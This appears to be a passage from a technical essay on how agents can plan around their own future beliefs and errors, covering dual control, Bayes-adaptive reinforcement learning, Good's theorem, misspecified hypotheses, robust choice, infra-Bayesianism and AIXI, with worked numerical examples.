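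A fallible self-model adds more when the agent can't work out its error rate from its present credences. The agent can use the model to predict that a drug or a faulty backup will mislead it tomorrow, and to represent mistakes in credences that it can't inspect precisely, as Chloe does. It can also record how often a sensor or a method has gone wrong, but a coherent agent has to use that record to revise its credences about the world and can't keep it as a separate doubt about itself. None of this lets the agent assign a positive probability to a failure that its credences rule out. If it suspects such a failure, it has to do what Dawid recommended and replace some of its credences in a way that its existing credences don't justify.

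## Planning for one's own changes of mind

The parcel robot can predict how each possible camera reading would change its credences about the door, but so far it has not used these forecasts. A planner can use them to decide whether a reading is worth getting, for example whether the robot should drive out of its way for a clearer view of the lamp. The standard method includes the agent's credences in the state it plans with. The plan can then account for changes in those credences just as it accounts for movement down a corridor.

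### Dual control

Control engineers met this problem early. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run, came out of work on autopilots. Each action such a controller takes both moves the aircraft and produces data about how the aircraft responds. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control, which means choosing actions with both effects in mind. Feldbaum held that a good controller needs some probing to learn about the system and some caution to keep it stable in the meantime.

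*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of controller. A feedback controller uses the measurements it already has. A closed-loop controller, in the paper's sense, also accounts for the measurements it will receive later. It can't predict exactly what they will be, but it can calculate how probable each one is and how useful it would be.

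In their example, a controller has two chances to push a quantity towards zero, and pushing has a cost. The controller has only an uncertain estimate of how strongly the quantity responds to a push, and in which direction. In one of the seven simulated cases, its best estimate of the response was zero, meaning that a push would have no effect. Four of the five practical methods therefore made no first push and learned nothing about the response, and their average cost was 24.1. The fifth, the closed-loop method, pushed anyway and had an average cost of 18.7, close to the 17.6 of the best possible first push. In the other six cases, every method made a first push to move the quantity towards zero and learned about the response as a side effect, and the closed-loop method had no consistent advantage.

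### Credences as part of the state

In machine learning, the same idea is called Bayesian reinforcement learning, as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out. It starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. If the agent doesn't know those probabilities, it has credences in hypotheses about them. These credences are its belief state, b.

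The next step is to define a new process, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states are pairs (s, b), where s is the state of the world and b is the agent's credences. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the agent knows how the new process behaves, even though it doesn't know how the world behaves. From its present credences it can calculate the probability of each observation and, using Bayes' law, the credences it would then hold. It can therefore, in principle, plan in the new process by ordinary methods.

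*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the value of a belief state as a recursion:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ].

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the agent's credences, and b′ is b updated by Bayes' law after the agent takes action a and sees s′. The formula contains no separate bonus for knowledge, so information has value only if it raises later rewards, through the term V(s′, b′).

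### Ten rounds

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds. In each round it chooses between a safe option, which pays 0.6, and a risky one, which pays 1 or nothing. The risky option is either good, with a 0.9 chance of paying in each round, or bad, with a 0.1 chance. The agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5.

If the agent ignores future learning, it expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per round from the risky option. It takes the safe one and gets 6.0 over the ten rounds. It learns nothing from the safe option, so it never has a reason to switch.

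Now suppose it tries the risky option once and keeps it only after a success:

| First trial | Probability | Credence in "good" afterwards | Risky option's expected payoff per round | Choice for the other nine rounds | Expected payoff from those nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | Risky | 7.38 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | Safe | 5.40 |

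The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 7.38 + 0.5 × 5.40 = 6.89. The trial lowers the agent's expected total by 0.1 in the first round and raises it by 0.99 over the remaining rounds. The trial would be just worth making even in a game of two rounds, where the expected total is 1.21 with it and 1.20 without it. It would not be worth making in a game of one round, because there would be no later choice to improve.

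The full recursion does slightly better than this plan, because it lets the agent go on learning after the first success. The world itself never changes here, so the state is just the credence b and the number n of rounds left:

Vₙ(b) = max{ 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(b), p(1 + Vₙ₋₁(b⁺)) + (1 − p)Vₙ₋₁(b⁻) }.

Here p = 0.1 + 0.8b is the chance that the risky option succeeds, and b⁺ and b⁻ are the credences after a success and after a failure. Working back from the last round gives a value of about 7.04. The best plan is to take the risky option until failures outnumber successes, then take the safe option in every remaining round. An agent that knew from the start whether the risky option was good would average 7.5.

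### Good's theorem

In this game, the agent gives up some expected reward to run the first trial. Suppose instead that it has a single round to play and can watch one trial beforehand without giving anything up. Without the trial, it gets 0.6. With the trial, it can expect 0.82 after a success and will play safe for 0.6 after a failure, so its average is 0.71. The difference of 0.11 is the value of the information.

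The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free information never lowers expected value for a coherent agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why it is better to bet on a probability based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

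To prove this, let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff of act j given that result. An uninformed agent must choose one act for all results, so the best it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). An informed agent can choose a different act for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). This can't be smaller, because the informed agent can choose the same act every time. The two are equal if one act is best whatever the result. For instance, a report on the risky option that is right only 55% of the time could raise that option's expected payoff to no more than 0.54, so the agent would play safe anyway and the report would be worth nothing.

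In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking doesn't change the facts. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof also makes an assumption about how the agent evaluates acts, and the theorem can fail for an agent that prefers whichever act would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. An agent that prefers the best news may refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it foresees that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there.

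The last assumption is that the agent is certain it will update correctly and then choose the best act by its new credences. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever result he sees. Suppose the agent with the free trial is in the prisoner's position. After a success it will play safe and get 0.6. After a failure it will take the risky option, which then yields only 0.18 on average. Watching the trial and then choosing yields 0.39 on average, so the agent should look away and play safe. If the worm works only some of the time, looking is worthwhile as long as the chance of reversal is below about 34%.

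Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds for any change of belief, Bayesian or not, that the agent now regards as learning, meaning that the change satisfies a form of the reflection principle. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false and examines what the proof presupposes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. The inequality itself is sound, so these disputes are about how often real choices meet its assumptions.

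### What the planner takes for granted

The planner in the ten-round game knows that it is ignorant and that it will learn, and it can foresee being misled. There is a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 that the risky option is good but fails on the first trial, which would wrongly leave the planner with a credence of 0.9 that the option is bad. The planner therefore models itself as fallible, but only with respect to in-class errors that result from unlucky evidence.

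The recursion doesn't cover faulty updating. It assumes b′ follows with certainty from b and the observation, so the planner assigns zero probability to forgetting a result or recording it backwards. It also doesn't cover a case in which all the hypotheses are wrong. If the risky option really pays half the time, the agent can't reach any belief state that represents that.

In the case of the prisoner's worm, calculating the value of 0.39 took two credences in "good" after a failure: 0.1, which the result supports, and 0.9, which the agent would actually have. The standard belief state holds only one number, which the planner uses both to estimate the odds and to forecast its own later opinion. A designer could add the second number to the state, and the planner could then prepare for the worm, much as the robot locks the gate to the bridge when it expects its map to revert. But the planner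 would still rely on its present credences to work out how likely the fault was and what the right answer would have been.

### Making the method usable

A ten-round problem with one unknown option is easy to solve because only the difference between successes and failures matters. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, in general, the number of pairs (s, b) grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes exact dual control as feasible only for relatively small problems.

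In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The agent can solve this problem exactly, with little computation, by calculating a score called a Gittins index for each option separately and taking the option with the highest score. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, proposed using bandits as local approximations to harder problems.

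Thompson sampling is simpler still. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes it as drawing one hypothesis at random from the belief state and acting as if it were true. An agent using this method would take the risky option half the time in the first of the ten rounds. It would do the same if only one round remained, when it could no longer use what it learned, because it never calculates the value of information.

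Guez and colleagues found a way to take that value into account without solving the recursion. Their program draws one hypothesis from the agent's current credences, simulates a single run as if that hypothesis were true, and uses the outcome to adjust its estimate for each choice made in the run. It repeats this process, and with unlimited simulations it converges on the best plan. In a standard maze problem, it earned an average of 965, compared with 671 for the best rival method they ran and 818 for the best earlier published result. On an easier problem, the leading methods performed almost equally well.

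Their program gets much of its speed from never updating credences during a simulation. Out of 1,000 simulated runs that start with the risky option, the program will treat the option as good in about 500, and 450 of those will begin with a success. Of the 500 in which it treats the option as bad, 50 will begin with a success. So the option is good in 90% of the runs that continue after a success, which is the correct credence even though the program never calculated it.

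### Agents that learn to explore

Another approach is to learn the plan through training. Designers train a network with a memory on many similar tasks and reward it for its total score on each, so it learns to explore to the extent that exploring raises that score. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this slows the first run. After training, the network's weights can stay fixed. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such agents, which adapt only through the growing record of their actions and observations.

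Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failed one. Early attempts earned credit for success in later ones. The comparison model had the same number of training attempts, but each attempt earned credit only for its own result.

| Task | Success on first attempt: comparison model | Success on first attempt: trained across attempts | Success within three attempts: comparison model | Success within three attempts: trained across attempts |
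|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the model did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect from an agent that spends its first attempt gathering information. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so the model was presumably learning from failed solutions instead of uncovering hidden facts. It also did better than the comparison model on two kinds of household task that neither had trained on, succeeding 81% of the time against 58% on one and 50% against 36% on the other.

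*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the belief-state idea to mathematical reasoning. If four answers are equally likely, a policy that can't respond to feedback finds the right one a quarter of the time, whereas one that rules out each failed answer always finds it. The paper's method trains a language model to treat candidate answers as hypotheses and drop those that don't fit the rewards so far. Models trained this way did better than those trained by standard methods and used as little as half as much text. Performance did not correlate strongly with how often a model reflected on its work, so reflective wording is poor evidence that a model tracks its own uncertainty.

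Without such training, language models have tended to explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the best setting of some switches. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.85, 0.58 and 0.68 on the three tasks, while simple search rules a few lines long scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77. The models often settled early on a good but inferior answer. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores don't describe the best current models. An explicit exploration method can also help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a finding by Arumugam and Griffiths that building a form of Thompson sampling into a language model can work much better than relying on prompts alone.

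### Self-model or bookkeeping

An agent can follow the best plan for the ten rounds by keeping a tally of successes and failures. It takes the risky option until failures outnumber successes, which doesn't require it to represent a credence. Guez and colleagues similarly define the augmented state as the state of the world together with the history of actions and observations. That history is a record of what has happened, and if the planner needs nothing more, calling its state a "belief" may only be a way of describing good record-keeping.

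But a tally is useless when a new kind of evidence turns up. Suppose a stranger offers a report on the risky option that is right 80% of the time. A planner with a belief state can work out that the report would move its credence to 0.8 or 0.2, and that having it before a single round would be worth 0.07. This planner forecasts its own belief, much as the robot did when reasoning about the note on its console. A simulating planner could also arrive at 0.07 by imagining the report under each hypothesis and finding the best response, without calculating a future credence.

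Trained networks also show that an agent can act well without a clear internal representation of its beliefs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on problems simple enough for the ideal credences to be known exactly. On a two-option bandit, an ordinary agent with a memory earned close to the best possible reward, but its internal states did not match the ideal credences well. The match was closer in agents that also had to predict their next observation and reward.

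The difference mattered on a harder problem with eleven options. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a small reward whose size revealed which option was best. Only the predicting agents learned the best policy. The ordinary agent learned to try the eleventh option but didn't consistently use the information it got. A compact belief state therefore seems to help with difficult exploration, but in these experiments the beliefs were about the options. An agent can have such a state without forecasting how it will change, and neither kind of agent had to plan explicitly with its future credences.

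A planner can use a record of evidence in place of a forecast of belief only because it assumes that the agent updates perfectly. The agent's future beliefs then depend only on its prior and what it will have seen. Real agents don't always meet this condition. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informatively worded option labels made language models explore less, which improved results when the labels fitted the rewards and badly damaged them when they didn't. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that large pretrained models often depart from the predictions of Bayes' law. To predict such an agent's future beliefs, a planner needs to know both what evidence the agent will see and how it will respond, and a record of evidence supplies only the first.

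## When the truth lies outside every hypothesis

The agent in the ten-round game could never have concluded that the risky option paid out half the time, because its credences in "good" and "bad" summed to 1, leaving none for the possibility that both were false. Any agent that spreads all its credence over a hypothesis class has the same limitation, since it can doubt each hypothesis while remaining certain that one of them is true.

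### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds on "75%" by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. About 37% of runs of 100 flips produce an imbalance at least this large in either direction.

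The difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero, so the lead keeps switching between the two hypotheses. But the typical difference also grows, to around 100 after 10,000 flips, so the agent tends to become more certain without getting any closer to the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, cite Berk's 1966 result that this alternation can go on forever when several false hypotheses fit equally well. Yet before the first flip the agent was certain that it would settle on the truth, much as Dawid's coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

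Even a tiny credence in the truth would have been enough. Suppose the agent had started with a credence of one in a million that the coin was fair. One head and one tail together favour "fair" over either rival by a factor of 0.25 / 0.1875 = 4/3. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the factor is about 1.8 million, and the agent's credence in "fair" is about 0.64. A credence of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' law updates a credence by multiplying it.

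A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee even when every hypothesis is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its predictions never fall far behind those of any hypothesis in the class. If the agent gave a hypothesis prior probability π, its total surprise exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/π) bits. For the coin, this limit is 1 bit. But after 55 heads and 45 tails, the better of the two hypotheses is itself about 13 bits behind "fair", which makes the record about 7,300 times more probable. The guarantee also requires a positive prior probability for each hypothesis, which is impossible if there are too many hypotheses to fit in even an infinite list. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports that for some such classes every Bayesian predictor, whatever its prior, falls further behind the best hypothesis at a steady rate, while another method does not.

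The damage from leaving out the truth varies. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that thinks a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's estimate approaches one half, which is a fair summary. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, then at the end of each run the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear at all in the next run. A small omission can also have a large effect. In an example from *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a person's model allows for a penalty where there is a reward, and an arbitrarily small reward is enough to change what she believes in the long run.

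Enlarging the class of hypotheses may not solve the problem. Gelman and Shalizi write that however many specifications they think of in their own work, there are always others they can't dismiss. Gelb adds that an exact description of an agent's world would be more computationally complex than the agent itself, and that the agent can't state a hypothesis that complex.

A commenter objected that an agent can learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute its predictions in general. In one example, an unknown rule gives each network of points a number. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are usually infeasible to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell the rules apart by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every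 other. With 50 points, the first rule gives 50 and the second gives 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class that people could specify and an agent could learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. Complexity alone therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning the true hypothesis, but the example gives little reason to expect that hypothesis to be in the agent's class.

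### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statisticians don't leave everything to Bayes' law. They use it to fit a model, then test the model against the data. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician uses the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one. Write y for the real data, yʳᵉᵖ for a simulated data set, and T for some summary that is large when the fit is poor. The check calculates

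Pr( T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y ),

which is the probability that a simulated data set would look at least as bad for the model as the real one does.

For the coin, T could measure how evenly the flips divide between heads and tails. Under either hypothesis, only about one in 90,000 runs of 100 flips would divide at least as evenly as 55 to 45. The check therefore counts against both hypotheses, whereas Bayes' law only compares them with each other. It also doesn't require a replacement hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury showed that Newton's theory had problems before anyone had a better one.

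In their own research on American elections, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves against survey responses, the two didn't match. They then let the effect vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

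A check can find only the errors that its summary is sensitive to. If the statistician compared the number of heads in the first 50 flips with the number in the last 50, she would probably find nothing wrong, because both hypotheses correctly predict that the two numbers will be similar. Statisticians also disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are powerful enough to be useful. And when a model fails a check, someone still has to think of a better one.

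In Gelman and Shalizi's account, that someone is the scientist. They compare the scientist to an employer and the Bayesian agent, now often a piece of software, to an employee that can't be trusted to report problems with its own assumptions. In a 2018 survey of agents that model other agents, the computer scientists Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone called for agents that question and revise their own model space. Such an agent would have to do the scientist's job as well. Even to run the coin check, it has to work out what data its model would produce, which means treating the model itself as something to investigate.

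### Robust choice

An agent can also keep its hypotheses and become more careful about acting on them. A betting example in Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) shows why this may be necessary. On each coin toss, an agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. The agent thinks the coin lands heads either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true rate is 60%.

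Bayesian learning favours the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy, R(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), which measures how quickly outcomes y drawn from p count against a model q. Here it is 0.08 for "40%" and 0.31 for "90%", so the agent becomes sure of "40%", bets on tails, and loses 0.2 per round on average. If it had believed "90%", which fits the data worse, it would have bet on heads and gained 0.2.

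The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a method for such cases into macroeconomics in 2001. An agent with model q values an act a at

V(a) = min over p of [ Eₚ[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p‖q) ],

where u(a) is the payoff and Eₚ is its average under p. It is as if an opponent could replace q with any other distribution to make the act turn out badly, but had to compensate the agent for moving away from q. The number λ represents the agent's concern that its model is wrong. If λ is close to zero, moving is so expensive that the opponent leaves q almost unchanged. If λ is large, the opponent can move a long way at little expense.

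For an agent that is sure of "40%", a bet on tails then has these values:

| Concern λ | Chance of heads in the worst case | Expected payoff in that case | Penalty for distance | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.66 | 0.39 | −0.27 |

Not betting is worth 0 whatever λ is, so the agent stops betting when its concern rises above 0.405. At that level, the worst case happens to be the coin's true bias, although none of the agent's hypotheses includes it.

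Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the method to an agent with several models. They distinguish "structured" models, which have some scientific rationale, from the "unstructured" alternatives around them, which are included only to guard against misspecification. Their main rule takes the worst case over both kinds, while Lanzani averages over the structured models according to the agent's credences.

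The method protects the agent only against wrong probabilities for events it has foreseen, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to an event the model rules out. If the agent's models allow a coin to land only heads or tails, the agent will never prepare for one that lands on its edge, however large λ is.

The formula also doesn't say how large λ should be. Lanzani ties it to the agent's record:

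λ = LLR / (c t).

Here t is the number of rounds so far, c is a constant, and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best distribution in a much wider set fits the record than the best of the agent's own models does. In the betting example, λ approaches 0.08 / c, so the agent ends up not betting if c is below 0.2. If the coin's true bias had been 40%, λ would have approached zero and the agent would have correctly kept betting on tails.

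Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, such an agent's long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could guarantee against every possible outcome. If one of its models is close enough to the truth, the agent also does nearly as well as the best action would. A standard Bayesian can fall short of the first guarantee, as the bet shows, and an agent that always assumes the worst can fall short of the second. But the right c depends on the decision problem, and the result doesn't cover bandit problems.

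The agent's behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit the results of a conservative policy well. As the bank becomes less concerned that its models are wrong, it tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit those results badly, so the bank becomes concerned again and returns to the conservative policy.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Hansen and Sargent's agent starts with exact models and allows for error when it chooses. Infra-Bayesianism makes the hypotheses themselves inexact. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), presented it as a solution to the failure of realizability. In the version set out by Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis gives each action a set Ψ of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent doesn't assign probabilities within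 the set. It values an action by the worst average payoff f that the set allows:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot that has ordinary probabilities for its own movements and for objects, but only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

Suppose every second flip of a coin lands heads, while the others follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary hypothesis must assign probabilities to the whole sequence, whereas an infra-Bayesian one can require heads on every second flip and allow anything on the others. If the agent bets 1 on heads at every second flip and stays out of the rest, it gains 0.5 per flip on average, whatever happens on the other flips. Appel and Kosoy define regret as the shortfall from the best payoff that a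 true hypothesis guarantees. They prove that in certain problems an agent's total regret after T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, so its average regret shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the environment responds to the agent's past behaviour.

The theory still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which some hypothesis in the class must allow for everything the world does but doesn't have to predict it. The hypothesis that anything may happen always meets this requirement, but it is useless because an agent relying on it would prepare only for the worst conceivable outcome of each act. The agent's designer therefore has to find hypotheses broad enough to include the truth but narrow enough to guide action. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and they leave open whether a fast one could do as well.

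Gelb uses a character called Omega to illustrate the advantage of using sets. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on it. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a player who bets wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to his own mistakes expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the player's answers and the correct ones, and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of about 48 cents per round (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10). A player whose hypothesis allows for every way Omega might choose will see that any bet has a negative worst case, and will decline. A Bayesian could also learn to decline if one of his hypotheses linked Omega's choice to his mistakes, but Gelb considers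 that an odd causal structure to have to accept.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implemented a small infra-Bayesian agent. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two options that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also occasionally lost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent and 65% for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to taking the worse option 99 times, while the Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

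These results are about bad priors, not out-of-class error, since even the overconfident Bayesian gave the risky worlds a probability of 1%. Another experiment shows a drawback of caution. The infra-Bayesian agent kept choosing the option with the better guaranteed payoff, and would have done so even if the other had repeatedly yielded more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when an adversary may be setting the payoffs, but elsewhere it would make the agent miss out on higher payoffs.

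### Thinking of something new

None of these methods tells an agent what to do when it finally thinks of the hypothesis it was missing. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's credences before and after its awareness grows, and E and F are any two events it already knew about. Suppose the parcel robot has credences of 0.6 that a door is open and 0.4 that it is shut, and then learns that doors can also jam halfway. If it gives this new possibility 0.2, the others fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and scales up the rest, while this rule adds possibilities and scales down the rest. It doesn't say how much credence the new possibility should get.

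That omission matters if the agent already has relevant evidence. Suppose the agent with the coin first thinks of "fair" after seeing 55 heads and 45 tails. If it just gives "fair" a credence of 1%, it ignores how well "fair" fits those flips. If it instead revises its starting credences to include 1% for "fair" and then applies Bayes' law to all 100 flips, it ends with odds of nearly 150 to 1 in favor of "fair". *Unforeseen Evidence* generalizes the rule to cases where an agent becomes aware of new possibilities and learns from evidence at the same time.

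Other people may also decide what an agent becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this as a possible objection to using the rule in strategic settings. For example, a contractor might tell a buyer about a cause of high costs that she had never considered. The buyer should ask why he mentioned it, and the answer may change the relative probabilities she gives to the familiar costs.

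Reverse Bayesianism describes how an agent should respond to a discovery, but not how it should anticipate one. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø's original theory left out an agent's beliefs about what it may become aware of, known as awareness of unawareness, and that they added these in 2017. Oliver Walker and Simon Dietz call having such beliefs "conscious unawareness".

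Past discoveries sometimes give an agent a reasonable basis for expecting more. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 beetles, and 12 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The method estimates a 12% chance that the next beetle will belong to a species she has never caught. She can make this estimate without describing the new species, but she needs a long record of similar discoveries, and she can't use the estimate to predict what the new beetle will be like.

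### Whether "none of these" is a belief about oneself

A simpler remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. Gelman and Shalizi deny that this is a small technical fix. To update its credence in the catch-all, the agent needs to know how probable the data would be if all its other hypotheses were false. For the coin, it might suppose that every sequence of flips would be equally likely, but that is the fair-coin hypothesis. Or it might suppose that every bias would be equally likely, in which case 55 heads and 45 tails favour the catch-all over "75%" by about 1,500 to 1 instead of 7,300 to 1. Either way, the catch-all becomes one more hypothesis about the coin and still leaves out possibilities such as Gelb's lengthening runs.

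If the agent doesn't specify those probabilities, it can't use evidence to update its credence in the catch-all, but that credence can still affect what it does. Suppose the agent in Lanzani's bet gives the catch-all a credence of ε, gives "40%" the rest, and assumes that it will lose if the catch-all is true. It then values a bet on tails at (1 − ε) × 0.2 − ε, and declines to bet if ε is above 1/6. This catch-all is only a cautious rule. A designer could get the same behaviour by instructing the agent to reject bets whose expected gain is too small, without mentioning the agent's model.

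A belief about oneself should also respond to evidence about how well the model is doing, and it should sometimes give the agent a reason to run a check or look for new hypotheses. A fixed λ in Hansen and Sargent's formula does neither. Lanzani's λ changes with the evidence, but the agent uses it only to decide how careful to be. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe a partly unpredictable world without referring to the agent's model. The naturalist's estimate comes closest, because "the next beetle will belong to a species that is not on my list" is about her list as well as beetles. It changes as she catches more, and it helps her decide whether to keep collecting. It is a fallible self-model, though it covers only one kind of omission.

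An agent can't use its credences over a set of hypotheses to express the belief that they are all inadequate, because those credences give that belief a probability of zero. It needs a second set of credences about how well the first is working. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its coin hypotheses are inadequate. It estimates that inadequate hypotheses would fail the evenness check half the time, while adequate ones would fail it once in 90,000 times. If the check fails, the odds that the hypotheses are inadequate go from 19 to 1 against to about 2,400 to 1 in favour.

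The estimate of "half the time" needs a source, perhaps experience with other models. It belongs to a second hypothesis class, about models and how they fail, and that class may also leave out the truth. The agent could add a third set of credences about errors in the second, but as with Tarski's levels of language, it could still represent mistakes at every level except the highest.

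## Ideal agents that predict themselves

One line of formal work tries to make a single hypothesis class large enough to contain the agent that uses it, rather than adding further sets of credences. These agents have unlimited computing power, so the argument that self-modelling takes too much computation doesn't apply to them, and studying them shows which other difficulties remain.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, interacts with its environment in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Its hypothesis class covers every environment that a program can simulate. Each environment ν has a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so a 20-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Write ξ for the weighted sum of all the environments'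 predictions. If the interaction lasts m steps, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

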